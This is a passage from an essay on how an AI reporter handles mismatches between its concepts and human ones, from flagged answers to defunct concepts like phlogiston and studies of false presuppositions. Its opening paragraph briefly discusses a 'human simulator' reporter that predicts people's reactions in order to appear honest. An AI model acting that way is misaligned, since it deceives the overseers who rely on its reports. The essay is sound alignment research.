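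The reporter needs g as well as h to write such a flag. A direct translator can get the value of a human concept right without predicting what anyone will do with it, but a flag depends on that prediction. A human simulator makes similar predictions and uses them to appear honest. Training a reporter to flag mismatches therefore gives it an ability that could also help it deceive, so engineers have to make sure it uses that ability only to choose the warning, not the answer.

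### Explanations built from the user's concepts

Researchers in automated planning have a method for part of this problem. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) notes that explanations need a shared vocabulary, but many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms. Its chapter on this "vocabulary mismatch" uses the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an explorer climbs ladders and avoids skulls.

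The user first supplies concepts, such as "there is no skull on the left", with examples of game positions where each one holds and where it doesn't. For each concept, the system trains a classifier, a small program that decides whether the concept applies to a new position. Then the user asks why the AI didn't follow some other plan. The system tries that plan in a simulator and finds the step where it fails.

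The system looks for a concept that the failed step required. It lists every concept that was absent when the step failed, then samples other positions in which the same step succeeded. It rules out any concept that was absent in one of those positions, because the step can't require it. The remaining concepts can go into an explanation, such as "You can't move left here, because moving left requires that there is no skull on the left." If the user's plan works but incurs a higher penalty than the AI's, the system looks instead for concepts that make one of the steps in the user's plan incur a high penalty.

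An explanation that survives a few samples could be a coincidence, so the system also estimates the chance that it is true. In a simple version of the calculation, let π be the initial probability that the step requires concept c, and let p be the share of positions in which c holds anyway. If the step has succeeded n times and c held every time, then

P(the step requires c) = π / (π + (1 − π)pⁿ).

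With π = 0.5, p = 0.5 and five successes, the probability is 0.97. If c holds in 90 per cent of all positions, the same five successes raise the probability only to 0.63, because c would often be present by chance. Classifiers also make mistakes, and Sreedharan and colleagues deal separately with uncertainty about whether a concept applied. With that uncertainty, an apparent exception counts against an explanation but doesn't rule it out.

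Sometimes the system rules out every concept in the user's vocabulary. This shows that the vocabulary is insufficient, and the system can try to acquire new concepts instead of offering a bad explanation.

Suppose the host asks, "Why can't I just clear out the rubbish and invite everyone back?" The AI simulates that dinner. There is no rubbish and no smell, but the windows are shut, the same guest is still infectious, and people fall ill. If the host's vocabulary includes "the windows are open" and "nobody arrives ill", both go on the list of his concepts that were absent from this dinner. Some simulated dinners end well with the windows shut, so open windows aren't required and only "nobody arrives ill" stays on the list. The AI can then flag the problem in words the host already uses. (This assumes that an infectious guest always infects somebody, since the method looks for strict requirements.)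 But if his only concepts were "there is no rubbish" and "there is no smell", the list would be empty because both were true of the dinner that failed, which shows that the AI can't explain the danger in his terms.

The system improves on the blanket disclaimer because it works out what to warn about by testing the person's own plan. It also tests for when the person's vocabulary is inadequate. However, its classifiers have the same weakness as the linear translations in the previous section. A low error rate on familiar cases doesn't show what they will do in unfamiliar ones, so the confidence figure is only as reliable as the examples behind it.

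### Familiar words with unexpected boundaries

Everyday categories may need flags too, not just antique science and fast-moving rods. *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members* (Rane, Lake and Griffiths, 2026) examined such categories, using objects and categories from a classic study by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis. That study used six categories, including fruit, vehicles and weapons, with twenty members each. Because a model can answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling patterns in its training data, the researchers also asked about mismatched pairs, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?", and compared the models' answers with those of human participants.

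The models differed from people in ways that Rane and colleagues call meaningful and surprising. They put "words", which Rosch and Mervis had included as a marginal example of a weapon, among the vehicles and the clothing. They also counted several vegetables as fruit and put objects from other categories among the weapons. The researchers also showed that such mismatches lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks.

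These answers probably don't all have the same cause. A botanist would also call a pumpkin a fruit, so some of the vegetable answers may come from a valid concept that isn't the cook's. People also speak of words as vehicles for ideas. It is harder to think of a sense in which words are clothing, so that answer may just be an error. A bare "yes" doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but a flag such as "yes, botanically" would.

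Other studies found differences in which members of a category people and models name first. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name members of categories. In the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer made up an average of 75 per cent of the models' answers and 34 per cent of people's. The models' most common answer matched people's in only five of these categories, but at least one person had also given 92 per cent of the models' answers. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian, found no significant overlap between the examples that people and models produced.

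Differences in typical examples matter even if everyone agrees on what belongs to a category. Someone who hears that there is a bird in her chimney will prepare for the kind of bird she thinks of first. These mismatches are hard to flag, because a model that has never represented the difference between its own concept of "weapon" and ours will use its own concept as if it were ours. The vocabulary-mismatch method at least makes the system learn the human concept separately, from examples people have labelled.

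### Teaching a better concept

A flag can also teach the person a concept that fits. The reporter could add, "What she had is called a contagion. It passes from one person to another, most easily indoors, whether or not anything smells." The host can then ask who else might be contagious, and for how long. He was unlikely to ask about the guests at all while he thought in terms of miasma.

Some machine concepts may have no existing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for them. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment"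 with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs systematically from the human one.

By the standard above, that subscript is a blanket disclaimer until somebody identifies the differences. It is useful for stopping people from assuming there are none.

A new word has to be useful in many situations and still tell people something. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, and "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing words are enough, because people can always describe a new concept at length. They accept that this may be possible but think it would stifle communication. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from it. This is a good argument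 for coining a word when engineers will discuss the same machine concept every day, but it is much weaker when a person has one question, because a sentence of description will usually be enough.

They tried a simple method. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. They added an embedding for a new word and adjusted only those numbers until prompts containing the word produced the desired kind of response. In this way they made words for human notions of response length and of diversity, and one for the model's own notion of a good response. That last one is more relevant here, because people can study the responses it produces to learn what that notion is.

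In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim, Geirhos and Oyvind Tafjord asked models to explain the new words in ordinary language. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt and checking whether it had the same effect as the word itself. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people would see as unrelated to the new word but that affect the model in a similar way. An AI asked to flag a mismatch by defining its terms could therefore give a definition that passes a test on the model but teaches a person the wrong thing.

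It is better to test whether the person can use the concept, and a chess experiment came close to doing this. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess at a superhuman level. They kept those that were new to human play and that another network could learn from example positions.

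The researchers then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had held a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess. The grandmasters tried a set of positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried fresh positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the fresh positions. Testing the players this way is much more convincing than asking them whether they had understood.

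Four people are too few to show how reliably such teaching works, and these four were unusually well prepared. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the idea of proximity from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that a learner can master, with help, things slightly beyond what she can do alone. A world champion may be close to understanding one of AlphaZero's ideas, while a beginner would see only an odd move. The host is fairly close to the idea of contagion, because he already knows that illness spreads through a room. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts whole societies without representing anyone's beliefs, and nobody knows whether people are close to its concepts. For those concepts, the approximate answer still has the advantage that nobody has to learn anything.

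Chess also has an outside standard, since AlphaZero's ideas win games. An overseer who learns a new concept from an AI about matters she can't check has no similar evidence that the concept is good.

### Whether everything needs a flag

If Hewitt and colleagues are right that even the concepts humans and AIs seem to share differ on careful inspection, a reporter that flagged every mismatch would flag nearly every sentence. It would have to explain, for example, that the chair is a pattern in physical fields and that the diamond has lost a few atoms since yesterday. The answers would become unreadable, and people might learn to skip the warnings, including those that mattered.

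A natural rule is to flag only the differences that bear on a decision. OpenAI's 2025 guidance had a similar rule for uncertainty, which a model should express whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". A mismatch isn't uncertainty, but the rule is easy to apply to both. The words "or should" are important because they cover a warning that a user needs but would prefer to ignore. The same guidance also discourages needless qualifications, ranking a confident right answer above a hedged one.

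Let a be what the person will do after the plain answer and b what he will do after the flag, and let U be the value of each action according to the AI's world model. The flag is worth including if

U(b) − U(a) > k,

where k is the cost of reading it. Suppose that if the host clears away the rubbish and invites the same ten guests, there is a 40 per cent chance that they all fall ill again. If he also keeps the infectious guest away, the chance that the other nine fall ill is 5 per cent. The flag reduces the expected number of illnesses from 4 to 0.45, which easily justifies two sentences. With the chair, a and b are the same action. The flag gains nothing, and even a small k is reason enough to leave it out.

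The rule answers the objection, but it requires the AI to know what decision the person is making. The host and the inspector ask the same question but need different warnings. Often the AI can ask why they want to know. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that a model weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, and elsewhere that it give the key points first and the details on request. Both suggestions are sensible for flags too. Neither helps when the host repeats the plain "yes" to a neighbour, who has a cesspit and must make his own decision. An answer that many people will rely on, or that goes into a permanent record, therefore needs a fuller flag than one given in conversation.

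A flag can also qualify an answer so heavily that it retracts the whole answer. Suppose a chemist in 1770 asks whether a log is full of phlogiston. "Yes, except that phlogiston isn't a substance, nothing of the kind leaves the log when it burns, and the fire takes something in from the air instead" is a flagged answer by the definition. But the qualifications retract everything the "yes" conveyed, and the chemist would have understood the reply sooner without the "yes".

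## Saying that the concept refers to nothing

The chemist might instead point at his log and ask, "Has the phlogiston left this log yet?" If the AI says "yes", he will conclude that the log used to contain phlogiston, and if it says "no", that it still does. Either answer confirms his assumption that phlogiston exists. The strongest case for the no-referent answer comes from questions like this one, where any direct answer endorses a mistake in the question.

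A direct answer also causes trouble with the next question. Suppose the AI takes "phlogiston" to mean whatever makes the log able to burn, and says "not yet". The chemist then asks how much phlogiston weighs. Metals get heavier when they burn, so the phlogiston that leaves them would have to have negative weight. The AI can switch to a different machine approximant or admit that there was never anything to weigh. Admitting this at the start would have saved the chemist some work.

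### The present king of France

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the sentence "The present king of France is bald". France has no king, so he appears neither on a list of bald things nor on a list of things that aren't bald. Yet it seems that either the sentence or its denial must be true. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, solved the puzzle by analysing the sentence as three claims joined together: France has at least one king, it has at most one, and he is bald. With K for "is now king of France" and B for "is bald", that is

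∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx).

The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. "The present king of France is not bald" then has two readings. It is false if it means that there is a king of France and he has hair, but true if it means only that there is no bald king of France.

P. F. Strawson disagreed in 1950. *Strawson* (Cohen, 2008) explains that, on his view, a speaker who utters such a sentence first picks somebody out and then says something about him. If the first step fails, the second can't happen, and the speaker has said nothing true or false. Russell thought the sentence entails that there is a king, whereas Strawson thought it presupposes one, meaning that there must be a king for the sentence to be either true or false.

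On Russell's theory, "yes" is a false answer to the chemist's question about the log. "No" is true if it means that no phlogiston has left the log, but the chemist will take it to mean that the phlogiston is still inside. On Strawson's theory, neither answer is true or false. So neither theory supports a bare "yes" or "no". A follower of Russell could say, "No, because there is no phlogiston", and a follower of Strawson could say, "Neither, because there is no phlogiston", and the chemist would learn the same thing from both.

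Russell later called the disagreement purely verbal, but he thought his own use of "false" was more convenient than Strawson's. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he supported this by imagining a country that bars from public office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. An atheist who used Strawson's theory to say that he didn't consider it false would seem "somewhat shifty". An AI could dodge a question in the same way by saying that a concept refers to nothing, so it should always give its reason for saying so.

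"Is there any phlogiston in this log?" doesn't presuppose that phlogiston exists, so "no" is a true answer on both theories. But the chemist believes that everything combustible contains phlogiston, so he will infer that the log can't burn, and he may stack it against the stove. This makes the true "no" more dangerous than a false "yes". A safer reply is, "There is no phlogiston in anything, and this log will burn."

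### A working concept that might be false

Phlogiston is an easy case because chemists gave it up long ago. Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) argues that concepts everyone still uses, such as belief and desire, may deserve to be given up too. Eliminative materialism is the thesis that our everyday understanding of the mind is a radically false theory, and that a completed neuroscience will replace it rather than reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the idea to Wilfrid Sellars and Paul Feyerabend. Sellars held that people understand their own minds through a theory inherited from their culture, though he thought the theory was correct. Feyerabend suggested in 1963 that it might be radically false.

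Churchland's first step is to show that everyday psychology, which he calls folk psychology, is a theory at all. People explain one another's behaviour with rough laws that they rarely state, such as these:

- If x fears that p, then x desires that not-p.
- If x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then (barring confusion, distraction and so on) x believes that q.

These laws have the same form as physical laws, except that they relate propositions instead of numbers. On this view, "belief" gets its meaning from the laws it appears in, much as Lewis thought theoretical terms do. The word may therefore refer to nothing if those laws are badly wrong.

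Churchland then raises three objections to the theory. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how infants learn before they have language. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and it covers less than it used to, since people once explained the wind's behavior by its anger and the moon's by its jealousy. While physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together, beliefs and desires have no clear place among them. He concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

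One of the futures Churchland imagines resembles an ontology mismatch. In it, neuroscientists discover that the states of a brain are best described as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how they move and interact. A sentence that someone would confidently accept is a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, like a shadow on a wall. Nothing in the brain follows the laws that beliefs are supposed to follow. Suppose someone asks an AI with this world model, "Does she believe that the bridge is safe?" According to Churchland, the right response is that there are no such states as beliefs. But he also says that the projections carry significant information and are good enough for communication. If so, the AI could truthfully report that she would confidently agree that the bridge is safe, which is probably most of what the person wanted to know.

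Churchland argues against rescuing the old concept in this way. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. Suppose an alchemist had defended alchemy against atomic chemistry by redefining its terms. He says that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to reflect light, to melt when heated, and to combine with other matter in the same state. Plenty of things fit that description, so he concludes that alchemy is basically right. The same trick works for phlogiston if "highly phlogisticated" just means "disposed to burn". Churchland objects that one could defend any theory like this, however bad it was.

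This is a good objection to an approximate answer that drops clauses from the concept role until something fits. It is less effective against Lewis, whose own theory doesn't give "phlogiston" a referent.

Some critics say that eliminative materialism refutes itself, because if there are no beliefs, a philosopher who asserts it expresses no belief and his words are meaningless. Paul Churchland replies with a parallel he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone denies that vital spirit exists, and his opponent answers that a man without vital spirit is dead, so his noises mean nothing. Both the critics and this opponent assume the theory in dispute. An AI that accepted eliminative materialism would still have a practical problem. People usually define honesty as saying what one believes, so the AI would need a new definition before it could honestly report that there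 are no beliefs. Churchland expects people to rebuild their norms in the new theory's terms, but he doesn't say what honesty would become.

### Success as evidence

The usual reply is that folk psychology works. Suppose a woman hears that her train to Leeds isn't running. A stranger who knows that she wants to be in Leeds by noon can predict that she will look for another train or a bus. His success would be a strange coincidence if nothing in her corresponded to wanting to get there. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor take such success as good evidence that the theory is true.

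Churchland admits that the success is remarkable but thinks it may have other causes. Alchemists could also do useful things with metals, but mostly because of what they learned as apprentices, since their theory followed their practice more than it guided it.

Bayes' theorem shows what the two sides disagree about. Let R be the hypothesis that a concept picks out something real, and S the fact that people predict successfully when they use it. Then

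P(R | S) / P(not-R | S) = [P(S | R) / P(S | not-R)] × [P(R) / P(not-R)].

An alchemist in his own workshop would get the results he expects whether or not the spirits exist, because he has done the same procedures before. The ratio in square brackets on the left is close to 1, so his success is hardly any evidence for spirits. The stranger on the platform has no such practice, so for him the ratio is much larger. On this test, "desire" does far better than the alchemists' "mercury". Churchland is right that success alone doesn't prove that a concept refers to something, but success in unfamiliar cases is quite strong evidence that it does.

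This suggests that before the AI says a concept refers to nothing, it should be able to explain why the concept worked as well as it did without supposing that anything fills its role. It can do this for phlogiston, because many combustible materials react readily with oxygen and people had learned from experience which ones they were. If the AI has no such explanation for a concept that people use successfully every day, it has probably overlooked something in its world model.

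### What to say after giving up a concept

Moral philosophers have worked out in some detail what people might do after giving up a concept. Moral error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe objective moral facts and that there are no such facts. In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, Matt Lutz imagines an error theorist called Errol, whose friend Rachel is watching a news report about a serial killer. "God, this is awful!" she says. "Isn't that right, Errol?" Errol is as repelled as she is, but he doesn't think that anything is awful in the sense she means. A reporter is in much the same position when its world model contains nothing that the questioner's concept refers to.

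Errol could drop moral language altogether. Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner defend this option, called abolitionism, and Lutz compares it to the way scientists dropped phlogiston. But if Errol tells Rachel that the killer did nothing wrong, she will think he approves, and he may lose a friend. Her mistake is the same kind that the chemist makes when he hears that there is no phlogiston in his log. Lutz also doubts that people could stop thinking in moral terms if they tried, because they learn to think that way so early in life. The concepts of belief and desire are probably at least as hard to give up.

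Richard Joyce recommends fictionalism instead. Errol would treat morality as a story worth playing along with, as a Sherlock Holmes enthusiast might when touring London. Lutz objects that a story shouldn't guide what someone does once he knows it's a story. The enthusiast doesn't run to Baker Street to warn Holmes about Moriarty, yet Joyce wants the moral fiction to keep people from stealing. The same objection applies to a reporter that treats a concept as a fiction. "According to phlogiston theory, it is still in there" is true if the log hasn't burned, but the chemist can't learn from it what will happen if he stacks the log against the stove.

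Lutz prefers substitutionism, which means using the old words for a new concept that keeps as much of the old one as possible. He distinguishes a concept's non-negotiable commitments from its negotiable ones. For example, if an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator existed but had never given Moses the commandments, people should say that God exists and that they were wrong about Sinai. But a creator who wasn't good wouldn't be God. An error theorist thinks that nothing satisfies all the non-negotiable commitments of morality. Something may still satisfy most of them, and Lutz suggests using moral words to talk about that. In one version, Errol answers, "Yes, it's awful", and means that he strongly disapproves.

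He admits that this is somewhat deceptive, since Errol can foresee that Rachel will take him to mean more. He defends it with the example of a scavenger hunt in which Steve and Rhonda have to find shapes with four equal sides. Rhonda confuses rhombuses with squares, so when Steve sees a rhombus he says, "There's a square." She gets what she needs, because the angles don't matter. But Steve can do this only because he knows exactly what Rhonda will use the word for. If she were measuring a window for a new pane of glass, calling a rhombus a square would be a costly mistake.

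Jonas Olson defends another option, conservationism. Errol would keep believing ordinary moral claims in daily life and remember only in philosophical discussions that they are false. Lutz considers this irrational. A reporter that worked this way would give different answers to the same question depending on who asked.

The table shows how a reporter following each option would answer the chemist's question, "Has the phlogiston left this log yet?", about a log that hasn't burned.

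| Option | Defended by | Reporter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism | Hinckfuss, Garner | "There is no phlogiston, so I can't say yes or no." |
| Fictionalism | Joyce | "According to phlogiston theory, no." |
| Substitutionism | Lutz | "No" (meaning that the log can still burn) |
| Conservationism | Olson | "No" (though it would deny in a seminar that phlogiston exists) |

The substitutionist gives an approximate answer while thinking that the word, in its ordinary sense, refers to nothing. He could also make the substitution openly by saying, "There is no phlogiston, but the log hasn't burned yet and it will if you light it." François Jaquet argues in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* that replacing moral judgements with beliefs about non-moral facts isn't a real alternative to abolitionism. If he is right, the open version is still a no-referent answer, with useful information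 added. It is also the best of these replies, because the chemist learns that his concept is defective and still finds out what he needs to know about the log.

### How often models challenge a false assumption

Researchers began testing how language models handle false presuppositions before chatbots were in wide use. In 2021 Kim and colleagues proposed splitting the task into listing what a question assumes, checking each assumption, and writing an answer that reflects the result. CREPE, a benchmark from 2023, contains real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rested on a false presupposition, compared with 21 per cent in Kim and colleagues' work. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found false presuppositions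 in about 13 per cent.

Later models still fail to challenge many of these assumptions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models that were current in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. It worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Even when the models reasoned before answering, they agreed with or gave neutral replies to between 26 and 42 per cent of the false claims, and between 37 and 70 per cent when the wording was most insistent. The researchers also read 240 answers in which one of two models had supported a false claim, and in 57 per cent of them the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning.

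Questions about things that don't exist are closest to the chemist's. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 questions with false premises, such as ones about a property of something that doesn't exist, to a small language model that runs on people's own devices. The model made up an answer 69 per cent of the time, much more often than comparable small models.

BullshitBench consists of nonsensical questions. According to the website Arena, models clearly rejected between 2 and 91 per cent of them across 88 configurations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejecting the most. In May 2026, petergpt, who created the benchmark, added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to *BullshitBench v2*. That model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

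A stronger model doesn't always do better. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on engineering problems about beams, some of them physically impossible because the beam would already have collapsed. In one set, it rejected none of the 20 impossible problems. When the assumptions were spelled out more clearly, it rejected 5 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. In a newer set, it rejected between 14 and 18 of 20, depending on how many other results it was asked for. It didn't reject any valid problems in these comparisons, so the increase wasn't due to a general tendency to reject more.

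Models rarely challenge sound questions unless prompted to look for mistakes. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one had a faulty premise. The models caught 49 per cent of the faulty premises and wrongly criticised 0.55 per cent of the sound requests. Wang and colleagues found a much worse trade-off among methods designed to catch false presuppositions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions in questions about cancer, it rejected at least 93 per cent of the false ones but accepted no more than a third of the true ones.

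Wang and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5 and estimated how each method would do in ordinary use. If V_F is the average score on questions with a false presupposition and V_T the average on sound ones, the overall score is

V = 0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T.

A method that gains two points on the first kind of question therefore does worse overall if it loses more than 0.3 points on the second. By this measure, none of the special methods did better than just asking the model the question.

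Lack of knowledge explains only some of these failures. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied a small model, Minerva-7B, which sometimes repeated a falsehood that a question presupposed although it had learned the correct fact. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used CREPE's questions to compare several small models' answers with readouts of their internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 when asked outright whether a question's premise was sound, and one scored 0.43. Every readout fitted to CREPE scored higher. The gap is a small example of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the models contained information about the false premises that was missing from their answers.

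A further experiment suggests that a model is more likely to accept a false assumption when it supplies something needed for the answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) used arithmetic problems that lacked a necessary number. When a question added the irrelevant claim that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total in dollars. When the question instead claimed, with no support from the problem, that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. A defective concept that people have used for generations usually supplies what is missing in the same way, so an AI may easily keep calculating with it.

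### Concepts that only the AI knows to be defective

All these tests rely on people who already know which assumptions are false. The models also have an advantage, because their training data includes the corrections. A model that says there is no phlogiston may be repeating a chemistry textbook. If an AI is the first to discover that a concept is defective, it has no textbook to repeat, and everything in its training data that uses the concept treats it as sound. The AI will therefore probably do better on the existing tests than on such concepts.

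Training could make the difference larger. If chemists had graded an AI's answers in 1770, they would have marked "there is no phlogiston" as a mistake and trained the AI not to say it. Fact-checking may not catch the problem. *XYBench* (2026) points out that many misconceptions concern how to break a problem down or which method to use, and that checking whether statements are true won't reveal them. A defective concept can be just as hard to catch if every statement on the checker's list uses it.

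False alarms would also matter more. If RPCBench's rates applied to ordinary questions, 13 per cent of which have a false presupposition, about 93 per cent of the AI's challenges would be justified. If only one question in a thousand used a concept that the AI alone could know to be defective, only about 8 per cent of its challenges would be justified at the same rates, and people would have no independent way to tell which ones. Even an AI that is usually right about phlogiston should therefore give its evidence when it says that a concept in current use refers to nothing.

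A closer test would use a model trained only on text written before people abandoned a concept. Researchers could give it the measurements that later changed people's minds, such as the weights of metals before and after burning, and then ask about phlogiston. The model wouldn't have read the right answer. Researchers could also ask about concepts from the same period that survived, to see whether it rejects those too.

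## Whether there is a fact about when a concept stops referring

Anyone who marks such a test has to know which of the old concepts referred to something. Most chemists would agree that "phlogiston" didn't. But two physicists could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether Newton's "mass" referred to anything. If the facts settle whether a concept refers, then "it refers to nothing" is true or false, and honesty can require an AI to say it or not to say it. If the facts don't settle this, even an AI that knows everything about the world has to choose its reply on other grounds.

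### One word for two quantities

Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same whoever measures it. In relativity no single quantity does both jobs. Relativistic mass, which is

m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

for a body of rest mass m₀ moving at speed v, gives the right momentum but varies with the observer. Rest mass is the same for every observer but gives the wrong momentum.

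Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that no fact about Newton's usage made his word "mass" refer to relativistic mass rather than rest mass, or the reverse. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the word, on this view, as "partially referring" to both, a relation Field called partial denotation. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true under every candidate meaning, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither.

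A reporter could apply this rule directly. Suppose a body with a rest mass of 4 kilograms flies past at six tenths of the speed of light, so its relativistic mass is 5 kilograms. Someone who knows only Newton's physics asks what its mass is.

| Question | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it more than that of a 3 kg weight on the bench? | yes | yes | "Yes" |
| Is it more than that of a 4.5 kg weight on the bench? | no | yes | no single answer |
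| Is it the momentum divided by the velocity? | no | yes | no single answer |
| Is it the same for every observer? | yes | no | no single answer |
| Are the last two both true of it? | no | no | "No" |

The last three rows show how approximate answers can mislead. A reporter that always chose the candidate giving the more favorable answer would say "yes" to both the third and fourth questions. The questioner would combine the answers and believe something false of both quantities. A reporter that gives approximate answers should therefore keep to one candidate throughout a conversation, or say when it switches.

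Field used a more everyday example in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people didn't distinguish an object's mass from its weight. A 12-kilogram rock on the moon weighs about as much as a 2-kilogram rock on earth. It therefore has more mass but less weight than a 5-kilogram rock on earth, so there is no fact about whether it is "heavier" in the old sense. A 60-kilogram rock on the moon has both more mass and more weight than the 5-kilogram rock, so it is heavier even in the old sense.

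The same rule gives a different result from Lewis's when candidates tie. He at first held that the word then names nothing. If germs and odour compounds have equal claims to be miasma, the reporter can still say that miasma is invisible, because both are, and that removing the smell won't remove the illness. It lacks a single answer only when asked whether miasma comes from rotting matter.

John Earman and Arthur Fine argued against the example of mass in 1977, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who agreed with them, could find no convincing case in the history of science that needed partial denotation. One difficulty is that physicists still disagree about which quantity should be called mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends the relativistic one, arguing that mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration and that this resistance grows with speed. Schaffner's gene may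 be a better example. The three definitions that biologists were using in 1950 all give the answer "yes" to "Are genes made of DNA?", but they don't all give the same answer to "How long is this gene?" It's hard to see what fact about those biologists would make one of the definitions the right one.

### One word on different occasions

Kitcher thinks there is usually a fact about what a word refers to, but that it can change from one use of the word to the next. In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), he imagines a millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impersonator to lead her public life. The impersonator moves to a new town and makes friends. When one of them promises to introduce a guest to the celebrated Eustacia Evergreen, he is referring to the millionairess. But when George tells Alice that Eustacia has invited them skiing, he is referring to the impersonator.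 Neither speaker knows that there are two women.

Kitcher finds the same pattern in phlogiston theory. Its founder, Georg Stahl, defined phlogiston as the substance that burning things give off. "Dephlogisticated air" was air with the phlogiston removed. No substance comes off in every case of burning, so on Stahl's definition neither term refers to anything. But Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, now called mercury oxide, and named the gas he collected dephlogisticated air. He tried it on mice and then on himself, and he was plainly describing oxygen when he reported that his breast felt "peculiarly light and easy".

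To find what a speaker referred to, Kitcher looks for the event that best explains why he said what he did. Priestley sometimes reasoned from phlogiston theory that mercury must take phlogiston from the air as it forms, leaving the air dephlogisticated. When he used "dephlogisticated air" in this way, the term went back to Stahl's definition of phlogiston and referred to nothing. His remarks about the mice go back to the gas they were breathing, so there the term refers to that gas. Kitcher calls the set of events that normally lie behind a community's uses of a term the term's reference potential.

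Even "phlogiston" sometimes referred to something. For a time Priestley and Richard Kirwan believed that hydrogen was phlogiston, and Priestley described hydrogen's properties while calling it phlogiston. Chemists also ranked metals as richer or poorer in phlogiston according to how easily they burned, and Kitcher thinks they were comparing the metals' affinity for oxygen.

If Kitcher is right, a reporter has to decide how to treat a term question by question, and needs to know what prompted each question. A list of terms that don't refer isn't enough. The reporter should say "yes" when the chemist asks whether a mouse will last longer in a jar of dephlogisticated air than in a jar of common air. It can also say "yes" when he asks whether zinc is richer in phlogiston than silver. If he asks how much phlogiston weighs, the right reply is usually that there isn't any, but that would be a poor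 reply to Kirwan if he were holding a flask of hydrogen and meant the gas.

The wording of a question doesn't always show what the speaker means. "Is the gas in this jar dephlogisticated air?" could come from an assistant checking a label, who should be told "yes", or from Priestley on the first day, wondering what the gas is. Kitcher concedes that two accounts of what a speaker meant can explain the speaker's words equally well. His critics go further and argue that in many of the interesting cases, the grounds for saying that an old term referred are no better than the grounds for saying that it didn't, so any verdict is arbitrary.

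Unlike a historian, a reporter can ask the speaker which meaning he intends, and often this will be enough. But a convinced believer in phlogiston will say he means both, because he thinks the gas in the jar is air with its phlogiston removed. (The host would say much the same about his two meanings of "miasma".) The reporter can then identify the assumption that joins the two meanings, which is what helped Lavoisier follow Priestley. It can say that the jar holds the gas from the red powder and that making it did not involve removing anything from air.

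### From words to what exists

All these accounts seem to let an AI draw conclusions about what exists from what a word refers to. The AI works out what "belief" would have to refer to, finds nothing of the kind in its world model, and concludes that there are no beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued this way when he defended a version of eliminative materialism in 1983, but he had given up the argument by *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996).

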